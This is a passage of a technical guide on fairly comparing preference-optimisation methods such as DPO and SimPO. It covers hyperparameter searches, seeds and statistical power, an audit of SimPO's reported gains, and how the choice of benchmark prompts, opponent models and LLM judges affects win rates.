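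SimPO's target γ can be unreachable even when the labels are right. In Fan and colleagues' test on pairs of similar quality, SimPO's win rate dropped to 3% with γ = 6 and β = 2. Those settings require a gap of 3 in average log-probability per token, so tokens of the chosen answer must be, on average, about 20 times as probable as those of the rejected one. On pairs of very different quality, the same range of γ changed the win rate by only about 1 point, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the effect of γ depends on the data. But they used β = 10 for those pairs, so the required gap was never more than 0.6. The difference in β could explain much of why γ had less effect there.

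Fan and colleagues also report that the chosen and rejected rewards both fall during training with methods of this type, much as in DPO. Their curves come from AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO that reintroduces the reference model to adjust the margin, so they are only indirect evidence about SimPO.

Monitoring requires a reference model even when the loss doesn't use one. Running a saved copy of the starting model over a few hundred held-out pairs and sampled answers takes little compute, and it makes these runs comparable with DPO runs.

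### Symptoms, logs and likely causes

| Symptom | What to log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls, but the model refuses less often or solves fewer problems | Chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, on held-out pairs | Likelihood displacement, often from pairs of similar answers |
| ρ keeps growing and never levels off | Distribution of βρ on training and held-out pairs | Near-unanimous labels, or answers that differ in an obvious surface feature |
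| The win rate jumps early and then stalls | Length of sampled answers, beside the SFT model's and the chosen answers' | Length growth |
| The win rate peaks partway through training | KL on sampled answers, and win rate at several checkpoints | Over-optimization, from a β that is too small or too many steps |
| Reported accuracy is high, but the model still favours rejected answers | Ranking accuracy beside the share of pairs with ρ above zero | A reference model that strongly favours the rejected answers |
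| Code that doesn't run, invalid labels, repeated words | Share of valid samples, and their log-probability under the reference model | Drift to unseen answers |
| A SimPO-type run collapses | Gap per token against γ/β, and KL from the starting model | A target too large for the data, or wrong labels |

Poor tuning can produce most of these symptoms too, so the table indicates where to look first.

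A comparison with a baseline that has failed in one of these ways provides little evidence of how good the new method is. In Xu and colleagues' test on competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. PPO's 7-point lead over the SFT model is informative, but its 22-point lead over DPO mostly reflects how badly the DPO run failed. On Anthropic's dialogues, where the DPO model clearly beat the SFT model, PPO's win rate against DPO was only 56%.

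PPO could have looked just as bad if Xu and colleagues had stopped at their first version, and almost any new method would have beaten it. In an earlier test on the same kind of problems, that version, with a batch size of 64, solved 7.7% of the problems when given a thousand attempts at each, while the SFT model solved 12.0%. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised PPO to 21.4%.

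## Training the new method and the baseline on equal terms

A DPO baseline can have as much room for improvement as Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO had, and the inventor of a new loss has little reason to look for it. It helps to decide before training how much work each method will get. A workable procedure is:

1. Start both methods from the same SFT model, with the same pairs, prompt format, maximum length and batch size.
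2. Choose the score that will decide between settings, and compute it on prompts that are not in the final test.
3. Give each method the same number of training runs, and search the learning rate, β and any other settings together.
4. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again.
5. Retrain the best setting of each method with several new random seeds.
6. Report the difference with an interval, corrected for the number of methods compared.

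### How much tuning can change

Mahadik and colleagues measured how strongly DPO depends on its settings. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the Olmo 3 mix of about 260,000 pairs. At every size they tried three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus one to nine further settings. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks that use a judge and seven benchmarks with fixed right answers.

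At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, which corresponds to the better model winning 84.5% of the time. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model. The learning rate and β each varied by only a factor of eight.

For comparison, a direct win rate of 56% corresponds to about 42 Elo points. A poor choice of learning rate and β can therefore produce an Elo difference seven times as large, even when both models are trained with the same loss.

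### Equal searches and equal compute

The learning rate and β have to be tuned together because both affect the size of the updates. The shape of the loss also affects update size, so the learning rate for a new loss shouldn't simply be copied from DPO.

Giving one method more tuning runs favours it in two ways. It is more likely to find a good setting, and it has more chances of a lucky score. Suppose that all settings of two methods are equally good and that each measured win rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On average, the best of 12 scores will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high, and the best of 48 about 2.2. The method with 48 runs will therefore lead by about 0.8 points on average, even though the methods are equally good. The real effect is smaller because scores on the same prompts share part of their error. Choosing settings on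 separate prompts removes the advantage from lucky scores, but the method with more runs is still more likely to find a good setting.

If two methods get the same number of tuning runs, a method with three settings to tune is searched less thoroughly than a method with two. That seems fair, since anyone who uses the method will face the same difficulty. A researcher who disagrees can plot each method's best score against the number of runs.

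In Mahadik and colleagues' results, too, the best value was often at the edge of the range they searched. On the Olmo pairs, β = 0.01, the lowest value they tried, gave the best average over all eleven benchmarks at every model size. When they repeated the nine shared settings on the UltraFeedback dataset, the highest learning rate was best at every size and the highest β was best at four of the five. The search would have to be extended in those directions to locate the optimum.

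Two methods trained on equal data can use different amounts of compute. In the runs for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a reinforcement-learning method beat DPO by 8.9 points on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, but it used 2.8 GPU-hours against DPO's 0.33. That result can justify using the method, but it doesn't show what DPO would have achieved with eight times the compute.

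*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a good check on whether extra training explains its method's gain. The method trains twice, first with DPO or SimPO, then again from the SFT model with the first round's result as the reference model. For comparison, the researchers also trained plain DPO for two epochs. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, DPO's length-controlled win rate was 36.3% after one epoch and 35.2% after two, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3%.

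### Which score should choose the settings

The loss on held-out pairs takes almost no compute to measure, but it is a poor guide to choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues score each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid for chat.

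Part of the problem is that β changes the loss even when the model stays the same. But even among settings with the same β, the rank correlation between a low loss and a high average benchmark score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive ρ, did no better overall. It tracked the benchmarks almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes (correlations of 0.95 and 1.00) but not at the three larger ones (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11).

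The benchmarks disagree about which settings are best. Depending on model size, the average correlation between two chat benchmarks' rankings of the settings was between 0.47 and 0.84. Between two benchmarks with fixed answers, it was between −0.10 and 0.27. At 8 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best average on the chat benchmarks, and a rate ten times higher gave the best average on the fixed-answer ones. Agreement among the chat benchmarks doesn't make them right, and which kind deserves more trust is a separate dispute. To compare two losses, it is enough that both searches use the same score. Otherwise, a baseline tuned for mathematics may look weak in chat only because it wasn't tuned for chat.

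Tuning on a single chat benchmark is risky too. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval's ranking of nine DPO settings had weak to moderate negative correlations with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42), while those three correlated strongly with one another (0.87 to 0.95). A researcher who tuned DPO on AlpacaEval alone could easily have chosen a setting that scored badly on the others.

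### Settings from elsewhere, and shorter searches

Borrowing settings from a smaller model or another paper saves compute, but Mahadik and colleagues found that it often fails. On the chat benchmarks, the nine settings shared across their models ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.70) and among the 4-, 8- and 14-billion models (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On the average over all benchmarks, the best setting for the 1.7-billion model was the worst for the 4-billion one.

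Settings also transferred poorly between datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, nine settings were tried on the Olmo pairs and on UltraFeedback, and the best on either dataset was the worst on the other. The content of the data may not be the only cause. With one pass over each dataset and the same batch size, the Olmo runs took about 2,031 steps and the UltraFeedback runs about 469. The shorter runs may need larger steps, which would explain why the highest learning rate always did best on UltraFeedback.

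An alternative that uses less compute is to start training the target model with many settings and drop the weak ones early. After 30% of training on the Olmo pairs, the ranking of settings by average benchmark score correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smallest sizes, 0.76 for 8 billion parameters and 0.63 for 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end. Training 12 settings for 30% of a run and finishing only the best four takes the compute of 6.4 full runs instead of 12.

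The early ranking is too unstable to settle the choice. In one UltraFeedback series, the correlation on chat benchmarks was 0.08 after 20% of training, then recovered to 0.72 at 30%. Mahadik and colleagues also measured this correlation only for DPO. If the new method learns faster than DPO but ends no higher, early scores will make it look better than it is. They are therefore better used to choose among settings of one method than to compare methods.

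They also used simulations to test programs that choose the next hyperparameter setting from earlier results. Most of these programs beat random search under most of the simulated conditions with a budget of about 16 full runs, but none did with a budget of two. For a small search, a plain grid or random search is good enough.

The study did only one training run per setting, so chance probably explains some of the differences between neighbouring settings and perhaps some of the reversals, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 295 Elo points.

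### Twenty variants, five seeds and no winner

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found none of 20 DPO variants significantly better than plain DPO, after five runs of each at 1.5 billion parameters. All methods ran in the same software, so only the loss differed. The Qwen 2.5 Instruct models were trained on pairs of their own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

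DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and SimPO lowest, at 38.2%. A test of ORPO against DPO gave a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant if it were the only test, but the study ran 19. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would still be a 62% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. The study therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. At that threshold, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and its score was lower.

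The correction is reasonable for a search through 19 candidates, but with five seeds it makes the test very insensitive. From the reported standard deviations, ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 1.05, and an uncorrected 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The lead would have needed to be about 6 points to pass the strict threshold. The study states that its design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. If both methods have DPO's standard deviation of 2.3, the chance is closer to 10%, even without the correction. Finding no significant winner therefore doesn't mean the losses perform equally well.

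An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between two methods at the 5% level takes about $16\,(s/\Delta)^2$ runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $s$ = 2.3, that is about 85 runs per method for a difference of 1 point, 21 for 2 points and 5 or 6 for 4 points, though the formula gives slightly too few when the number is very small. Instead of giving all 20 variants that many runs, one can use the first sweep as a screening and then test only ORPO against DPO with fresh seeds. The second test needs no correction for the other 18 variants.

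ORPO's lead, if it is real, may come mostly from the supervised term in its loss rather than the odds-ratio term. In a separate set of runs at the same size, plain supervised training on correct solutions reached 54.4%, better than every offline preference method in that set.

### Seeds that change nothing

In these experiments, changing the seed often failed to change the order of the data, because the software never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data. Runs with different seeds were therefore identical, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. After the fix, the same three seeds gave 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

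In the sweep of 20 variants, twelve ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which suggests that the seed had no effect on their training. Yet the reported accuracy varies between runs for every variant. Identical models that always choose the most probable next token should give identical answers, so it is unclear why accuracy varied for those twelve, and their p-values are hard to interpret. Comparing the training losses of two seeds after a few steps would show whether the seed affects training.

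The estimate quoted in earlier sections, that the choice of loss matters by about 1 point, also seems to predate the repair. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other on GSM8K in the original runs and within 3.2 points in the repaired ones. These figures measure accuracy, not win rates. On harder competition mathematics, five methods differed by 0.5 points, but all five had trained on GSM8K problems and hardly differed on tasks other than GSM8K.

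### From worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion

In the study, SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring looks for a number anywhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
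|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth of five at 7 billion parameters. Under strict scoring, it leads DPO by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the errors are independent. The 7-billion results predate the repair, so each effectively comes from a single run.

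The study also trained the larger, 7-billion-parameter model differently, using LoRA, which adds small matrices and trains only those. It trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar scores, so LoRA may not be the cause. But the 3-billion-parameter models mostly failed on format (the untrained one scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring), and the study did not include a full training run at 7 billion.

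SimPO's poor result at the smaller size may have a simpler cause, its hyperparameters. The study reports using each variant's published default settings, but it lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while the SimPO paper recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With β = 0.1, the target gap γ/β is 5 in log-probability per token, so the chosen answer's tokens would have to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. The initial slope of the loss is also more than twenty times smaller than with β = 2 and γ = 1. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how a properly tuned SimPO would perform at either size.

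The null result in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* fits a wider pattern. The paper cites Lucic and colleagues, who found in 2018 that most variants of generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, did no better than the original under controlled conditions. It also describes a 2025 comparison by Spangher and colleagues, which used 3,500 runs to compare 17 algorithms at a single model size. That is about 200 runs per algorithm, enough for a serious search over settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* spread about 240 runs over several model sizes and many more losses, so it could look for differences in results across model sizes but had no runs left to tune each loss.

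### An audit of SimPO's lead over DPO

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its method outperforms DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The claim is worth checking because many later papers treat SimPO as the baseline to beat.

The "up to" figure comes from one of four starting models. The table shows SimPO's score minus DPO's, in points, for all four. The AlpacaEval columns use win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical queries and uses an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

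| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | +6.4 | +8.3 | +6.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +5.3 | +9.9 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | +3.8 | +4.8 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +4.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 |

SimPO's average length-controlled lead is 5.0 points. It is ahead on both chat benchmarks in every row, which is very unlikely to result from chance in the choice of prompts. However, the published standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points don't include variation between training runs.

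Meng and colleagues trained both methods on the same data. They first ran supervised training on the two base models with a public chat dataset, then used the UltraFeedback pairs. For the instruct models, they sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. All methods used a batch size of 128 and one epoch, which had worked best in preliminary tests. For Llama 3 Base, they even chose the sampling temperature based on DPO's results and then used it for every method.

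The hyperparameter searches were less equal. Meng and colleagues list three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. Each method also had four learning rates, so if they tried every combination, DPO had 12 settings and SimPO had 48. They did tune their baselines, and they warn that earlier work may have neglected this. On Mistral 7B Base, where the lead was largest, SimPO's chosen β, γ and learning rate were all at an edge of their ranges, so a wider search might have helped SimPO too.

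The last column shows losses on GSM8K that the headline result leaves out. Compared with the SFT model, SimPO lost 5 to 18 points in all four cases. DPO lost 6 to 19 points in three cases and almost nothing on Mistral Instruct. ORPO gained on both base models, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its supervised term.

### What later comparisons found

Three later papers trained both methods again or tabulated their results, as baselines for other methods. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) combined components of several DPO variants. Pan and colleagues needed DPO and SimPO models as starting points for Pre-DPO, and Fan and colleagues included both methods in their tests of ξ-DPO. The table again shows SimPO's score minus DPO's on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in every row except the third.

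| Comparison | Starting model and conditions | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, one epoch | +10.0 | +3.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, three epochs, further tuning | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | As in the second row, Llama 3 70B as judge | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Base | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −2.5 | −7.0 |
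| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Base | +9.9 | +9.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | The same, pairs from a stronger reward model | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | +9.9 | +14.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | +2.0 | −1.9 |

The first two rows show why the number of epochs belongs in the search. From the first row to the second, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 38.0% to 43.7%, while SimPO's rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%. About 4 points of DPO's gain came with the two extra epochs and about 2 with further tuning. Training both methods for one epoch therefore favored SimPO, which was already near its best result while DPO was well below its own. The third row compares the same two models as the second, but with a different judge, and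 most of SimPO's remaining lead disappears.

Pan and colleagues ran the most even hyperparameter search. They first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They then tried four more learning rates with the two best settings of each method, for a total of 15 DPO runs and 20 SimPO runs. SimPO beat DPO when training started from either of the two base models, but lost to it when training started from either of the two instruct models.

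On the two base models, DPO did best at β = 0.005, the lowest value Pan and colleagues tried and half the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. The two teams used different base models but the same datasets for supervised and preference training. If Meng and colleagues had tried lower values of β, DPO might therefore have scored higher on Mistral 7B Base, and the 6.4-point lead might have been smaller. Pan and colleagues' own 9.9-point gap on Qwen2.5 Base could be too large for the same reason. In all four of their settings, SimPO did best at the highest β they tried, so the best value is uncertain for both methods.

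Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's length averaging helps less when a pair's two answers have similar lengths, as they do in the pairs sampled from the instruct models. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Meng and colleagues also sampled pairs from their instruct models, and SimPO still led there by 4 to 5 points.

SimPO's 9.9-point lead over DPO on Mistral Instruct in Fan and colleagues' paper comes mostly from a weaker baseline. Their DPO model scored 20.3%, compared with 26.8% in Meng and colleagues' paper, while their SimPO model scored 30.2%, compared with 32.1%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with UltraFeedback prompts and the same stronger reward model, DPO scored 51.9% in Fan and colleagues' table but only 38.0% after one epoch in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. These gaps of 6.5 and 13.9 points between DPO scores are larger than SimPO's original lead over DPO. A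 new method's score therefore can't be compared with a DPO score copied from another paper, even one with the same starting model and a similar recipe.

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO leads in length-controlled win rate in eight of the ten later comparisons, but in raw win rate in only five. The length-controlled results show that the original finding wasn't a fluke of one tuning run. Sun's comparison on Gemma 2 gave the same split. Together, these results suggest that SimPO usually does better than DPO once the score is adjusted for length, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. How much better depends on DPO's β, the number of epochs and the judge, so 6.4 points is not a reliable estimate for a new model.

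Comparing whole methods also can't show which part of SimPO helps. Zhao and colleagues added single components to a DPO model trained for three epochs. Averaging the log-ratios over length raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%. The raw win rate barely changed, and the answers became about 10% shorter. Adding a target margin like SimPO's γ lowered the scores, with or without length averaging. A run that changes only one component of DPO takes no more compute than another full baseline, and it directly tests the proposed explanation for a new loss.

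## Choosing the prompts, the opponent and the judge

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the judge removed most of SimPO's lead over DPO. The prompts and the opponent can change a result just as much. It is best to choose all three before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick the combination that favours the new method.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford released AlpacaFarm, a simulator that made it cheap to compare training methods this way. It used language models instead of people to label preference pairs and judge the results. A researcher could develop a method on simulated preferences and pay for human ones only at the end. An experiment cost about $70 and took hours in simulation, compared with $3,150 and days with human feedback. AlpacaFarm also included reference implementations of PPO and other methods for comparison, and its test prompts became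 the benchmark AlpacaEval.

### The standard test sets

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original settings of most of the common benchmarks. JudgeArena itself is an open-source program that runs several of them with any judge. The WildBench row below follows its developers' 2024 paper. The agreement figure for Arena-Hard v2.0 comes from *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) and is based on 22 models.

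| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Default judge | Form of verdict | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions from five earlier test sets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | One token naming the better answer, weighted by its probability | Rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, with length control |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 hard queries from Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels, from much better to much worse, in both orders | Correlation of 98.6% with human rankings |
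| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard queries and 250 creative writing tasks from Chatbot Arena | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1, or Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | The same five levels, with a correction for style | Kendall correlation of 0.33 to 0.51 with Chatbot Arena, depending on the judge |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | None by default | GPT-4 | A score from 1 to 10 for each answer | Over 80% agreement on single comparisons |
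| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from logs of real chatbot conversations | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels or a score from 1 to 10, with a checklist for each task | Correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena for top models |

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes the automated pipeline that selects the Arena-Hard prompts. A language model labels user prompts for qualities such as specificity and required domain knowledge, and the pipeline keeps the challenging ones.

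The figures in the last column can't be compared directly, because they come from different correlation measures and different sets of models. Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, is usually lower than other rank correlations. Models are easy to rank correctly when they are far apart in quality, and much harder to rank when they are all strong, as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test. Two models that differ only in their training loss are usually closer still, so a correlation of 0.98 across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that a benchmark can separate two such models.

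The official versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have hardly changed since 2025. AlpacaEval's code last changed on 9 August 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* page, and Arena-Hard's data was last updated on 1 May 2025, according to LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Both benchmarks are still in use. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen preference-training methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. JudgeArena supports MT-Bench and both versions of Arena-Hard but not WildBench. Other toolkits may leave out part of the original procedure. EvalScope's version of AlpacaEval, for example, has no length control, according to its *alpaca_eval* page. The human ranking that developers used to validate these benchmarks, however, keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows new models added in October 2026.

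The prompts should resemble the tasks the model is meant for, and their difficulty should suit its ability. Lushtaku and colleagues tested several open models on the benchmarks, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Qwen3.5 9B scored 78% on AlpacaEval, 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 50% on v2.0. Olmo 3 7B scored 44%, 51% and 13%, and Apertus 8B scored 9%, 13% and 2%. Arena-Hard v2.0 would therefore suit a comparison of two training losses on the Qwen model, but Apertus would probably score close to zero with either loss.

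### Why a very strong or very weak opponent hides differences

The opponent is usually a fixed outside model, the SFT model, or the rival method itself. A fixed outside model is convenient because each new model needs only one set of verdicts, and the new model's score can in principle be compared with many others. Comparison with the SFT model shows whether preference training helped at all. Neither of these choices compares the new method directly with its rival.

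Suppose a new method would beat a DPO model on 56% of prompts, ignoring ties. Its odds of winning are then 56/44, or 1.27. If the Bradley–Terry model applies to whole language models, the new method's odds against any third opponent are 1.27 times the DPO model's. The table shows what an evaluator would see on 500 prompts, assuming independent errors.

| Opponent | DPO model's win rate | New method's win rate | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
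|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DPO model itself | – | 56.0% | 6.0 above 50% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| A third model as good as the DPO model | 50.0% | 56.0% | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| A very strong model | 9.3% | 11.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| A very weak model | 95.3% | 96.3% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Both extreme starting points occur in published results. Jang and colleagues report that a DPO model trained from Mistral 7B Base won 9.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard v0.1, and that all thirteen methods and variants trained from that base model scored between 5.6% and 16.0%. The first version of AlpacaEval used the older model text-davinci-003 as its opponent, and GPT-4 had a 95.3% win rate against it, according to a leaderboard preserved on PyPI, the Python package index. An SFT model can likewise become too weak an opponent once preference training works well.

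Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this effect on Arena-Hard v2.0. They had five open judges compare every pair among the 22 models on all 750 prompts, which took about 866,000 verdicts. They then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one opponent, using each model in turn as the opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs. The correlation was 0.82 when the opponent was o3, the strongest model, and 0.83 when it was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest.

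On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so counting wins on those prompts can't show how the others compare. Even when degrees of losing count, two models received different verdicts against o3 only 45% of the time. With o3-mini, the best opponent on this measure, they did so 61% of the time. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, a one-sided test needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires about 1,000 prompts in total with o3-mini as the opponent and about 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark's 750.

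The choice of opponent and the choice of judge seem to matter about equally. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the opponent matters at least as much. Changing the opponent moved the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the best and worst of 22 opponents tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The standard deviations are closer, at about 0.06 across opponents (with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge) and 0.07 across judges.

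To evaluate a new training method, they recommend using that method's model as the common opponent for every rival. With up to three models, comparing all pairs takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside model. Only a full ranking of many models requires an outside opponent, which should be neither the best nor the worst. A small trial can identify a suitable one, since estimates of how often each opponent separates the models, made with ten prompts and at least three models, had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results.

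### How A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A

Comparing two models by their win rates against a third assumes that preferences are transitive, so that the model with the higher win rate is also the better of the two. Win rates can violate this even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a test has equal numbers of factual questions, coding tasks and story requests, and the judge ranks three models from best to worst as A, B, C on facts, B, C, A on code, and C, A, B on stories. A beats B on facts and stories, B beats C on facts and code, and C beats A on code and stories, each with a win rate of 67%. If C is the common opponent, B scores 67% and A only 33%, even though A beats B in a direct comparison.

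A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent on a single prompt, for example when it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare each pair of answers twice in each order, averaged its preferences, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The verdicts were inconsistent on 68 prompts (8.4%) for three models of similar quality, compared with 32 (4.0%) for three models far apart in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were inconsistent on more than 20% of prompts in every trio they tested.

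Most of the 68 cases involve a tie, for example where A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, the verdicts were inconsistent on only 23 prompts (2.9%), and these were essentially full cycles. On 22 of the 23, at least one of the three verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning causes cycles independently of its sensitivity to order, but in this trio only the one remaining prompt supports that claim.

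Cycles between whole models were rarer still. Xu and colleagues found none when they averaged the verdicts from both orders. When they kept one randomly chosen verdict per prompt, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. This cycle could easily be noise. If three models are equally good and the errors in the three comparisons are independent, chance produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

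Milder violations are more common. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should also beat Claude 68% of the time, but the measured win rate was 72%. Changing the opponent also reordered the leaderboard. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 opponents, though chance must account for some of the swaps between closely matched models.

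Comparing all pairs and fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model removes the dependence on a single opponent. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised the length-controlled Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that means four more of the 190 pairs are in the right order. This improvement is too small to justify the extra verdicts when comparing only two methods. One direct comparison in both orders is enough, and it doesn't require assuming transitivity.

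### Head-to-head matrices in practice

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of opponent. Their methods also learn from how much higher the chosen answer was rated than the rejected one. One, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of this gap from βρ inside DPO's loss, so pairs with a large gap need a larger margin. Another, ML-RDPO, adds a squared penalty that pulls βρ towards the gap.

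RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of six comparisons (three starting models on two benchmarks). Viano and colleagues also compared every pair of methods directly. For each starting model, they printed a matrix in which each entry is the win rate of the row's method against the column's. Readers can therefore look up how RDPO did against IPO, for example, instead of inferring it from each method's score against GPT-4. RDPO had high win rates against all the other methods from all three starting models. ML-RDPO generally did even better when training started from Mistral or Zephyr, but slightly worse from Llama.

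In these matrices, A's win rate against B and B's win rate against A should sum to 100%, but they often don't, because Viano and colleagues had each pair judged twice independently. The difference from 100% roughly shows how much the verdicts vary. If A wins 56% against B in one entry and B wins 48% against A in the other, the two estimates of A's win rate are 56% and 52%, and their average of 54% is a better estimate than either.

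A matrix can't correct for unequal training. Viano and colleagues tried five values of the extra setting in each of RDPO and ML-RDPO and chose the best by its AlpacaEval score on Zephyr, although AlpacaEval was also one of the final tests. DPO kept its usual β and learning rate. They did retune the baselines in their experiments with smaller models.

### Closed and open judges

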